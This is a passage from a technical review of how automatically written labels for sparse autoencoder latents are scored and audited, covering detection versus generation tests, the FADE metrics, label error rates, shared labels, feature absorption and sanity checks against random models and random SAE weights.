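In generation scoring, a model writes new texts to fit the label, so researchers don't need a collection of test texts. The label's hit rate is the fraction of these texts that activate the latent. If ten texts written for "suspension bridges" all activate the toy latent, the hit rate is 1.0. Ten texts written for "transport infrastructure" might include one about a bridge and one about a tunnel, with the rest about motorways, airports and railway stations, for a hit rate of 0.2. Generation scoring therefore favours the narrow label. The accurate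 label, "bridges, tunnels and aqueducts", would do well on both tests, so a large conflict between the two scores suggests that neither label is accurate.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, use a version of this test to evaluate adapters that help a frozen model describe its own vectors. They ask the model under study to write a very short conversation that exhibits the label, then run the conversation through the model and the SAE. The text counts as a hit if the latent is non-zero anywhere in it, excluding the start-of-text marker. The hit rate is a kind of precision, measured only on the text the model writes. The test doesn't measure recall, so a label that describes only a small part of what activates the latent can get a perfect score.

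Counting every non-zero value as a hit makes the test easy for latents that fire often. The language-specific latents in Andrylie and colleagues' study are active on more than 10% of tokens in their language. If a latent fired on 10% of tokens, independently of one another, it would fire at least once in 88% of 20-token texts, whatever its label. Han and colleagues avoid much of this problem by counting a hit only when the activation is at least half of the latent's highest known value.

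With that stricter threshold, labels written by Neuronpedia's method had hit rates between 0.09 and 0.75 in the twelve layers that Han and colleagues tested, while the correlations from simulation were between 0.52 and 0.70. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the hit rate was 0.09 and the correlation 0.65. Each layer's figures are rough because they come from only ten latents, but a fairly high simulation score does not guarantee that anyone can use the label to activate the latent.

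One case from that layer closely resembles the toy example. Neuronpedia's method described a transcoder unit as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". Han and colleagues found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and concluded that it responds to "can't". A judge given the broad label would accept nearly every activating text and few random ones, but a generator given the same label would often write "don't", which does not activate the unit.

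### Effects on the output

The scores so far concern the texts that activate a latent, not its effect on what the model writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested that effect with a multiple-choice question, while Paulo and colleagues measure how much easier the label is to predict from the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{text with the latent amplified})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{ordinary text})\big]$$

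A separate language model supplies the probabilities. If the altered text contains many numbers and the label is "numbers", the first term is higher and the score is positive. Paulo and colleagues compare latents only at a fixed intervention strength, measured as the average shift in the model's next-token probabilities, because a strong enough intervention would make the model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe.

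For this test, they wrote new labels from the tokens that each latent promotes. The scores correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing scores of the ordinary labels, so some latents that seem hard to interpret from their activating texts have an effect that is easy to describe. For example, one latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but its input is hard to describe simply, and its detection score is only 0.6. A filter based on detection scores might well discard such a latent.

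### Four measures at once

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, argue that a single score can't show what is wrong with a label. Their framework has four measures:

- **Clarity** is their version of generation scoring. If *p* is the probability that a text written for the label activates the latent more strongly than a random text does, clarity is |2*p* − 1|. For a latent that is zero on nearly all random texts, this is close to the hit rate, provided that ties count as half.
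- **Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural texts. A judge rates how clearly each text expresses the label, from 0 to 2, and the activations on texts rated 2 are compared with those on texts rated 0.
- **Purity** uses the same ratings, but ranks the texts by activation and measures how well the texts that fit the label are concentrated at the top. Its formula is average precision, the sum of (*r*<sub>*j*</sub> − *r*<sub>*j*−1</sub>)*p*<sub>*j*</sub> over all thresholds *j*, where *r* is recall and *p* is precision. If the first, second and fourth of five texts fit the label, purity is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92.
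- **Faithfulness** measures the effect on the output. It is (*R*<sub>max</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *R*<sub>0</sub>), where *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share of continuations that fit the label with the latent set to zero, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest share at any strength tested. The score is zero if no strength raises the share.

Different faults in a label lower different scores. One latent that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" is labeled "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the texts that activate it contain the word "belt". Its clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing rather than use the expression. A latent that responds to several unrelated things tends to have low purity, even if its label correctly describes its main concept.

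Puri and colleagues evaluated labels for 1,000 randomly chosen latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents. These are the averages:

| Source of the labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Their own method, from strongly activating texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Keywords from activating texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
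| Ten most promoted tokens | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The keywords come from TF-IDF, a simple statistic that finds words unusually common in a set of texts. They match Neuronpedia's labels on clarity and beat them on responsiveness, which is a poor result for Neuronpedia's labels, since those are written by a language model. The researchers' own method leads, but this is less informative because they had used FADE to improve its prompts.

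Scores also vary with the size of the SAE. In an SAE with about 65,000 latents, the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell to 0.29, while responsiveness fell only to 0.64 and purity to 0.56. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes an exact description harder to write. By contrast, Paulo and colleagues found a higher median detection score in Gemma 2 9B for the SAE with about 131,000 latents (0.74) than for the one with 16,000 (0.70). The two studies used different models and labels, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that detection against random texts doesn't penalise less exact labels.

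FADE also shows what can happen when researchers use a score to select training data. Choi and colleagues had finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to describe neurons, using the descriptions with the highest simulation scores. Puri and colleagues found that many of the finetuned model's descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity. The top tenth by simulation score were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own method produced descriptions of the same neurons with slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to the finetuning data, but did not test this by retraining the model on descriptions selected differently.

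The framework has three weaknesses. It leaves out texts with the middle rating, which removes borderline cases that could expose a slightly wrong label. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reuses the four measures and leaves out these texts too. The faithfulness test multiplies a latent's highest activation by up to 50 without checking whether the model still writes sensible text. Puri and colleagues run that test only on latents that reach 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness, so the test largely excludes latents whose effect on the model's output is clearer than the kind of text that activates them.

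### When detection and generation choose different labels

Pepper and colleagues examined the conflict between detection and generation on a Goodfire SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Each of their adapters produces six candidate labels per latent, by injecting the vector at six different scales. They then choose one candidate by its detection F1 and another by its hit rate. The two are often different, as in these cases:

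| Latent | Chosen by | Label | Detection F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #3890 | Detection | "Technical explanations of how software systems work" | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| | Generation | Embedded systems or operating systems (shortened) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| #10243 | Detection | "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| | Generation | "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code" | 0.17 | 1.00 |
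| #9848 | Detection | "The person's name is being requested or provided" | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | Generation | "The assistant is asking for the user's name" | 0.31 | 1.00 |

Pepper and colleagues chose their published cases for maximal disagreement. They ranked 1,000 latents for each of two adapters by

$$\Delta = \big(F_1(\ell_{\text{det}})-F_1(\ell_{\text{gen}})\big)+\big(HR(\ell_{\text{gen}})-HR(\ell_{\text{det}})\big)$$

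where *HR* is the hit rate and the two ℓ are the labels chosen by detection and generation. They printed the top five for each adapter. Latent #3890 has a Δ of 1.80, and the maximum is 2. The ten cases show how far the scores can diverge, but a typical latent will have a much smaller gap.

In their explanation, a latent has a core of concepts that activate it reliably and a periphery of related concepts that activate it less reliably. A broad label includes the periphery, which raises recall and therefore F1. A narrow label directs the generator to the core concepts.

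This is plausible, but a hit rate of 0.00 for the broad label of #3890 needs more explanation. None of the technical explanations that the generator wrote for the label activated the latent, so there must be many such texts that do not activate it. The F1 of 0.80 probably depends on the test set having few of these texts among its non-activating examples, as in the first row of the toy example. If the test was balanced, 0.80 is not far above the 0.67 that a judge would get by accepting everything. The narrow label's F1 of 0.00 is just as serious, because it means that the judge accepted none of the activating texts.

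A label's measured quality can also depend on what the generator tends to write. The main difference between the two labels for #9848 is that one specifies that the assistant asks for the name. The generator may have written conversations in which the user gives a name without being asked.

There is some evidence of the conflict beyond these extreme cases. In their random sample, Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE latents with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. The labels for these latents were close to the right concept but not precise enough to activate the latents. Across all of Pepper and colleagues' test latents, the adapter with the better average detection score had the lower average hit rate, though both differences were small.

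When labels are chosen by score, even a small bias in the score can become a systematic error in the training data. Choosing them by detection against random texts tends to make labels broader across the whole collection, and choosing them by hit rate tends to make them narrower.

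## How often are published labels wrong, and in what ways?

A low score doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the judge, the test texts or the latent may be at fault instead. A more direct check is to read the texts that activate a latent and compare them with its label. Meng and colleagues did this for 200 latents before building their explainer's training set. They drew the latents at random from the roughly 262,000 in a Gemma Scope 2 SAE at layer 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, and took the labels from Neuronpedia.

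### What people find when they check

The strongest examples showed no coherent pattern for 155 of the 200 latents. Meng and colleagues judged the labels of the other 45 and found 23 accurate and 22 inaccurate. So 11.5% of the latents had both a clear pattern and an accurate label (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 17%). Among the latents with a clear pattern, 51% of the labels were accurate (95% confidence interval roughly 37% to 65%).

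The error rate is 49% without the 155 patternless latents and 88.5% with them. The higher rate is the relevant one for training data, because an explainer trained on unfiltered labels is trained on the labels for these latents too. The lower rate seems a fairer measure of the labelling model, since no short description would have fitted the patternless latents' examples.

The intervals account only for sampling error. Meng and colleagues made the judgements themselves, looked only at the strongest examples, and don't report how often two people agreed. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a more thorough procedure, in which two raters also looked at weaker examples and at the tokens each latent promotes. The raters still expected mistakes in both directions, such as settling on one meaning for a latent that has several, or missing an abstract pattern.

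The SAE in the audit probably also has worse labels than most. Meng and colleagues later used a language model to filter the labels of twelve SAEs, four in each of three Gemma 3 models, and trained on 12,000, 24,000 or 48,000 pairs, depending on how many passed. In each model, only the SAE about halfway through the layers had too few passing labels to train on 24,000 pairs. In the audited SAE, between 5% and 10% of the latents had a label that passed, including those set aside for testing. At layer 16 of the same model, the share was at least 19%. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dip when testing its explainer at five depths of Gemma 2 9B, with all three scores falling at the halfway layer.

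A second audit had much more favourable results. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers independently sorted the latents of a smaller SAE. For each latent, they could see passages from across its activation range and three labels by different models, including two labels from Neuronpedia.

| | Meng and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | Gemma 3 27B, layer 31 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
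| Latents in the SAE | About 262,000 | 16,384 |
| Latents judged by hand | 200 | 88, 85 and 106 |
| No coherent pattern | 77.5% | 43–46% |
| Clear pattern, accurate label | 11.5% | 45–51% |
| Clear pattern, faulty label | 11% | 5–9% |
| Accurate labels among latents with a clear pattern | 51% | 84–91% |

The percentages in the right-hand column come mostly from a classifier that extended each expert's judgements to the rest of the SAE. As a check, one of the paper's authors rejudged 233 of the latents with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Measured against these new judgements, the experts' average F1 across the categories was 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's was only 0.23 to 0.29. These latents were harder than average, because the system had picked ambiguous ones for the experts to inspect, but the 5–9% for faulty labels is still a very rough estimate. It may also be too low for a single label,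 because the experts judged the three labels together, which gave the labelling models three chances to mention the pattern.

Some of the difference is probably real. The smaller SAE has a sixteenth as many latents, and Puri and colleagues' scores for Neuronpedia's labels also fell as SAEs grew. For latents with a clear pattern, the two audits put the share of wrong labels anywhere from about one in ten to about one in two. Both found that patternless latents are a bigger problem than bad descriptions of latents with a clear pattern. Automatic scores don't reliably identify patternless latents. When Kim and colleagues sorted the latents by scores alone, using their default thresholds, 58% of the patternless latents in the reference set were classed as well explained.

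Automatic tests on other SAEs also give high failure rates. He et al. ran the input test from Gur-Arieh et al., which uses sentences written from each label. Across two layers in each of three models, Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote, failed between 30% and 62% of the time. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 passed more often at every layer, by 4 to 21 percentage points, so at least some of the failures were due to the default labels.

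### Kinds of error

The table gives one real case of each common kind of error. The last column is inferred from how each error arises, because neither audit counted all these kinds on a random sample.

| Error | What the label describes | What the evidence shows | Likely to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions" | The latent responds to text about the Dart programming language | Systematic |
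| Too narrow | Coffee | The latent also fires on "coffins" | Often scattered |
| Topic or meaning instead of the token | "lasting, enduring, eternal states" | The strongest token is always "forever" | Systematic |
| Token without its context | Every "stop" | The unit fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" | Systematic |
| Pattern imposed on mixed examples | "careful examination of records" | An expert found no pattern that fitted the examples | Scattered in content, systematic in confidence |
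| Weak activations ignored | The concept of a buffer | The latent also fires on "buff" and "Buffy" | Systematic |
| Effect on the output missed | "plural nouns" | Some latents with this label also predict "are" or "were" | Systematic |

The Dart case comes from He and colleagues, who picked it to show their explainer at its best. A sentence about an HTML button, written from the broad label, did not activate the latent. A sentence about Dart's core library activated it at 135.5, well above Neuronpedia's recorded maximum of 80.6. One sentence per label is weak evidence, but the vagueness is recognisable in two other default labels they print. Both begin "Technical terms related to", though their explainer connects one latent with HTML and CSS and the other with database migration code.

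*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that Neuronpedia labels incorrectly. The latent fires on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The labelling model may have seen the phrases in technical texts and described the texts. Li and colleagues found this label while reading 100 outputs of their explainer that a judge had scored zero against Neuronpedia's labels. They attributed 43.5% of the zeros to noisy or incorrect labels. This is not an error rate for labels in general, because they chose cases where the explainer disagreed with the label.

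Meng et al. found several latents, including the "forever" latent, that respond to a specific word although their labels describe a broader meaning. Another is labelled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", but its strongest token is always "lively", whether the text is about a debate, a piece of music or a place. A stronger labelling model doesn't necessarily avoid this mistake. He et al. show a latent that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, but GPT-5's label describes a grammatical category, "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". Human audits may undercount such errors, since one of the experts in Kim et al.'s study remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones.

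The opposite mistake is to name the token and leave out the context. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use the "stop" example from Bills and colleagues to point out that a label covering every "stop" still gets a high score. They expect this kind of failure to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific. Both mistakes occur in Kim and colleagues' reference set of 233 latents, where the labels missed a surface pattern in 16 cases and a contextual one in 11.

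Labels that are too narrow often result from an accidental feature of the examples, which differs from latent to latent. The title of Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt's *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) comes from such a case, although the label could equally have missed a spelling pattern, since "coffee" and "coffins" start with the same letters. Whether a label is too narrow can also depend on how literally someone reads it. One of Kim and colleagues' experts rejected the description "missing" for a latent because few of the examples seemed to match, but later accepted it after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted".

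When the sampling rule makes labels too narrow, as with the buffer latent, the error is systematic. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations", meaning that a latent may have other meanings that appear only when it fires weakly.

In Kim and colleagues' SAE, latent 582 was labelled with the phrase "careful examination of records". An expert who could not find a concept in the examples took this one from the labels, then went back to the examples and found several that did not fit. The concepts invented for patternless latents will vary, but nearly all of these labels sound as confident as the good ones, so the false confidence is systematic. The label for a mixed latent can be less misleading. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes one latent as covering cookies "in food/recipe or web-technology contexts", which at least shows that there are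 two senses.

Most labels also leave out the latent's effect on the output. When He and colleagues ran the output test, the default labels succeeded 33% to 69% of the time. The lowest figure is no better than chance in the original version of the test, so the labels may have been no help at the worst layer.

### When many latents share a label

An accurate label can still fail to distinguish its latent from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) defines *descriptive collision* as several latents having exactly the same label. The paper analyses 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 70M, using labels that human experts had written for a study of circuits in these models.

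The experts used only 235 different labels, so 82.1% of the latents share their label with at least one other latent, and 40.3% with at least nine others. The most common label, "plural nouns", covers 101 latents. McCann reports that a label covers 3.07 latents on average, but this average gives a label used once the same weight as one used 101 times. The label of a randomly picked latent covers more than 20 latents on average, counting only the fifteen most common labels.

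McCann also measures how far a label narrows down the choice of latent. With *N* latents, of which *n*<sub>*a*</sub> have the label *a*, the labels provide

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits of information. Suppose there are eight latents, four with the label "plural nouns" and four with labels of their own. Identifying one of eight takes 3 bits. Half of the time the label is "plural nouns", which leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore 1 bit, and the labels provide the other 2. In McCann's data, they provide 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents, and "plural nouns" alone accounts for roughly a third of them.

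These numbers probably overstate collision in an ordinary SAE. Nearly all of the most common labels concern the number or gender of nouns, pronouns and verbs, so the collection is much more uniform than a random sample would be. The experts' labels are also very short, averaging three words. McCann expects collision to be worse among machine-written labels, but he did not test any.

He and colleagues studied machine-written labels for 2,000 latents from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the similarity of the labels with the similarity of the latents' decoder directions. Their collision rate, which is meant to catch similar labels on dissimilar latents, was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 6.66% for Claude's. Both sets of labels described the same latents, so more than half of the collisions under the default labels came from the labelling rather than the SAE. These rates are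 not comparable with McCann's 82.1%, which counts identical rather than similar labels and ignores the latents' directions.

A shared label isn't always an error, because two latents that fire on the same texts for the same reason should have the same label. Of the 106 labels that occur more than once in McCann's data, 60 occur at more than one layer. McCann treats latents at different layers as distinct, which is right if the aim is to identify a particular latent. But an explainer should give the same description to two latents that carry the same concept through successive layers. McCann allows that some shared labels may be harmless.

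The experts' notes show that other collisions hide real differences. Their notes on latents labelled "plural nouns" include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages", which the label leaves out. Of the 70 latents with notes, 39 have qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Training only on the short labels discards this information.

Many pairs fall between these extremes. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares two latents from separately trained SAEs that both have "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On texts about families, almost all of the first latent's activity (measured by energy) corresponds to the second latent, but only about 55% of the second's activity corresponds to the first. A label about parents might be complete for the first latent and too narrow for the second.

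McCann proposes a test that could help separate the harmless collisions from the harmful ones. For each latent, the test finds others that fire on many of the same texts, then collects texts on which only one of the two fires. A judge given the label rates how likely each text is to activate the labelled latent, and should rate the texts that do activate it higher than those that activate only its neighbour. A label that fits both latents equally well would succeed about half the time. McCann has not run the test, but collecting the texts would be useful on its own, because two latents that almost never fire separately are near-duplicates and their shared label is not an error.

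His less demanding alternative is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label. This would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009, even for latents that respond only to plural nouns. Choosing training data this way would discard correct labels along with vague ones.

Near-duplicate latents can also have labels that differ too much. He and colleagues show two latents with similar decoder directions, which their explainer connects with the verbs "has" and "have". Neuronpedia's label for the first describes possession or ownership, while its label for the second names the word "have". Such differences are scattered errors if they vary from pair to pair. A vague label shared by latents that respond to different things is more likely to be a systematic error.

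## What can be wrong with a latent that has an accurate label?

A label can describe exactly when a latent fires even though the latent isn't a unit that the model uses. The toy latent that combined French and bridges was an example. An audit that compares labels with activating texts would not find this fault, because the two match. Better labelling would not fix it either, although it can fix wrong labels and some of the labels that several latents share.

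### How an SAE can divide concepts badly

In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. For example, a small SAE might have one latent for bridges, while a larger SAE for the same model has separate latents for suspension, stone and railway bridges. All four labels can be accurate. The model's activations must differ somewhat between the three kinds of bridge, or the split would not improve the reconstruction. But the model may still represent all three with the same bridge concept, active alongside different other concepts in each case. How finely the SAE divides the concept depends partly on the number of latents, which the researchers choose.

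*Feature absorption*, which Chanin and others described in 2024, is harder to notice. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, explain it with a general latent for "math" that fails to fire on a text when a more specific latent for "algebra" fires instead. The cause is the penalty on active latents. Suppose the model represents mathematics as (1, 0) and algebra as (0, 1). A geometry text then has the activation (1, 0), and an algebra text, which contains both concepts, has (1, 1). With λ at 0.1, as in the earlier example, two possible SAEs compare as follows:

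| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the "mathematics" latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder direction of the "algebra" latent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Latents active on the geometry text | Mathematics | Mathematics |
| Latents active on the algebra text | Both | Algebra only |
| Loss on the geometry text | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss on the algebra text | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both SAEs reconstruct both texts perfectly, but the one with absorption has the lower loss. Its mathematics latent does not activate on algebra, because the latent's encoder vector is (1, −1), which gives 1 for the geometry text and 0 for the algebra text. The label is accurate, since every text that activates the latent is about mathematics, but anyone who assumes that a text contains no mathematics when the latent is inactive will be wrong about algebra. The algebra latent's decoder direction has also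 changed, and its cosine with the model's mathematics direction is now 0.71, although its label mentions only algebra.

Absorption is one cause of low *sensitivity*, which means that a latent often fails to activate on texts very similar to those that activate it. To measure sensitivity, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts that activate a latent and had it write ten more of the same kind. If the 15 texts all mention watermelons, the new ones should too. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the latent. The procedure uses no label, so a bad label can't lower the result. In preliminary trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some of the labels were too general.

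Tian and colleagues applied this test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 tested latents with an auto-interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check whether flaws in the new texts explained these results, human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate their latent with texts that had activated it. They judged 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the activating texts, compared with 83% for a control group of real activating texts.

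The 6% figure may well be too low for the SAE as a whole. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired rarely or needed a long context, which reduced their sample from 10,000 latents to 2,061. They also found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Detection tests that use random non-activating texts would miss most cases of low sensitivity.

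The latents an SAE learns also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with different seeds learn different latents from the same data. If latents were simply the model's own units, the seed should make little difference, and McCann cites the finding as a sign that a latent is not a canonical object. One seed might lead to latents for stone bridges and steel bridges, and another to latents for road bridges and railway bridges, with accurate labels in both cases. The two latents about parents in the previous section may be a real example, since they came from separately trained SAEs and overlapped only in part.

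### Good scores without a trained model

If accurate labels were evidence that a model uses its latents, latents from a model with random weights should score poorly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all of a model's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and randomized the other weights. In a third, they used Pythia's original weights from before training. They trained SAEs on the activations of each version, then used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each SAE and to judge the labels by fuzzing.

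They also needed a control that should fail, so they took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. This left no word with a consistent vector.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The result was weaker for small models. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the randomised versions had relatively low scores. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that scores clearly separated trained single-layer models from random ones.

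One explanation is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose the input vector is **x** = *D***z**, where **z** lists the few concepts or words that are present and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The sparse list **z** is the same, but the directions are new. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on the word "bridge", and a labelling model can describe it accurately. The random model can't make good use of the latent, because its predictions are useless. Real networks also have non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that these may even make the activations sparser.

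Trained models do differ from randomised ones in the kind of latent they produce. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. The entropy is zero if all of a latent's activation falls on "bridge", and 2 bits if it is spread evenly over "bridge", "tunnel", "aqueduct" and "viaduct". In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there respond to more abstract properties. In randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. An earlier study of chess models, which Heap and colleagues cite, also found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

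Heap and colleagues claim that average scores can't establish that SAEs learn anything from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the result valid but partly due to the auto-interpretation pipeline. That fits the entropy result, since a single-word latent will get a perfect score on a test that rewards any predictable pattern.

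### Good scores with random SAE weights

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. It compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The first freezes the decoder directions at random values. The second freezes the encoder directions at random values, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", lets the decoder directions move but keeps each one at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

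GPT-4o mini labelled 200 latents from each SAE, and a detection test used 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per latent. For one SAE design, average accuracy was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 for the soft-frozen baseline. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that you can't tell from such scores whether an SAE has found meaningful directions.

The soft-frozen baseline is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept's direction. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, where the typical cosine between two random directions is only about 0.02, so training can make the alignment almost 30 times stronger than chance. The two baselines with fully frozen parts are the stricter tests, and they mostly did worse:

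- **Reconstruction.** A fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance and the soft-frozen version 79%. The figure was 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder.
- **Labels.** With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had labels that scored above 0.7.
- **Editing facts.** This test copies latent values from one word to another, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language that people speak there. Full training scored 0.72–0.74, a frozen decoder 0.57–0.62 and a frozen encoder 0.63. The soft-frozen version reached 0.78.
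- **Classification from one latent.** Full training and a frozen decoder both reached 0.70, and a frozen encoder reached 0.65. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any category by chance.

Trained SAEs therefore have an advantage over truly random directions, but a label score alone is weak evidence of how much training has shaped a direction. Korznikov and colleagues introduced the soft-frozen baseline after noticing that decoder directions stay near their starting values even in ordinary training. If this is common, each decoder direction in an explainer's training set contains a large random component unrelated to its label.

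Their synthetic experiment tests more directly whether SAEs find the right directions, because the researchers chose those directions themselves. They created activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the same number of latents as there were directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably true in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all from among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK recovered 99.9% when every direction was equally common, so the task was solvable in principle. However, the directions were active independently of one another, which is unrealistic for language.

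A small difference between benchmark scores is weak evidence either that two SAEs differ or that they perform equally well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the metrics of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Two metrics failed several checks, and the others also gave noisy scores when the same SAE was retested with a new seed. Korznikov and colleagues ran their labelling test only once per SAE, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.90 may be noise.

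### Do good labels predict what a latent does?

A label that predicts activations well doesn't necessarily predict what happens when researchers change the latent. Huang and others found this for single neurons, in work that McCann cites. For SAE latents, the best evidence so far is the slightly negative correlation that Paulo and colleagues found between fuzzing scores and intervention scores. Two audits from 2026 help explain why a label can predict activations but not the effects of changing the latent, although neither audit scored labels.

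Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of the model and the SAE, without any texts, to find latents whose most promoted tokens form a coherent group, such as "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 9B met this criterion, though the share depends on thresholds they set by hand. To check the predicted effect on the output, they set individual latents to zero and measured the change in the score of the most promoted token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents with similar decoder lengths. These latents do affect the output as predicted, but the test is biased in their favour because it measures the effect on the very token they promote.

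Liu and Deng also looked for latents that steer attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. Some latents strongly affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Removing one of these typically changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable latent. Others cause later tokens to attend to the token where the latent is active, and for these the ratio was at least 9. A label based on activating texts or promoted tokens can be accurate and still omit this role. In most layers of the Gemma 2 models, latents with coherent promoted tokens were less involved in attention than other latents, so the latents that are easiest to describe may not be representative of the SAE's latents as a whole.

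The second audit shows that a latent can predict something while having little influence on it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 3 1B and 4B for latents whose activity predicts wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. A label such as "questions the model gets wrong" might describe such a latent's activity fairly well. The researchers discarded latents that mostly tracked the format, the topic or the letter of the correct answer, then removed or amplified the rest one at a time.

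When Nourbakhsh and colleagues intervened on the selected latents in the text of the question or its options, 0.189% of wrong answers became correct, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active latents. The selected latents have some influence, but far too little to be called the cause of the errors. The direction of the effect also changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. They changed only one latent at a time, which could understate the effect of a concept that the SAE has split into many latents.

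### What a perfectly labelled training set would teach

Even if every label were accurate, an explainer would learn the SAE's way of dividing up concepts. An explainer trained on a small SAE might describe a vector as "bridges", while one trained on a large SAE might describe the same vector as "suspension bridges". The level of detail would come partly from the number of latents rather than from the model under study.

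Absorption would also affect the explainer. In the toy example, the explainer would learn to answer "algebra" for the vector (1, 1), which also contains mathematics, and its training data would never include the model's algebra direction on its own. The error is systematic because the same penalty encourages absorption wherever one concept nearly always occurs with a more general one.

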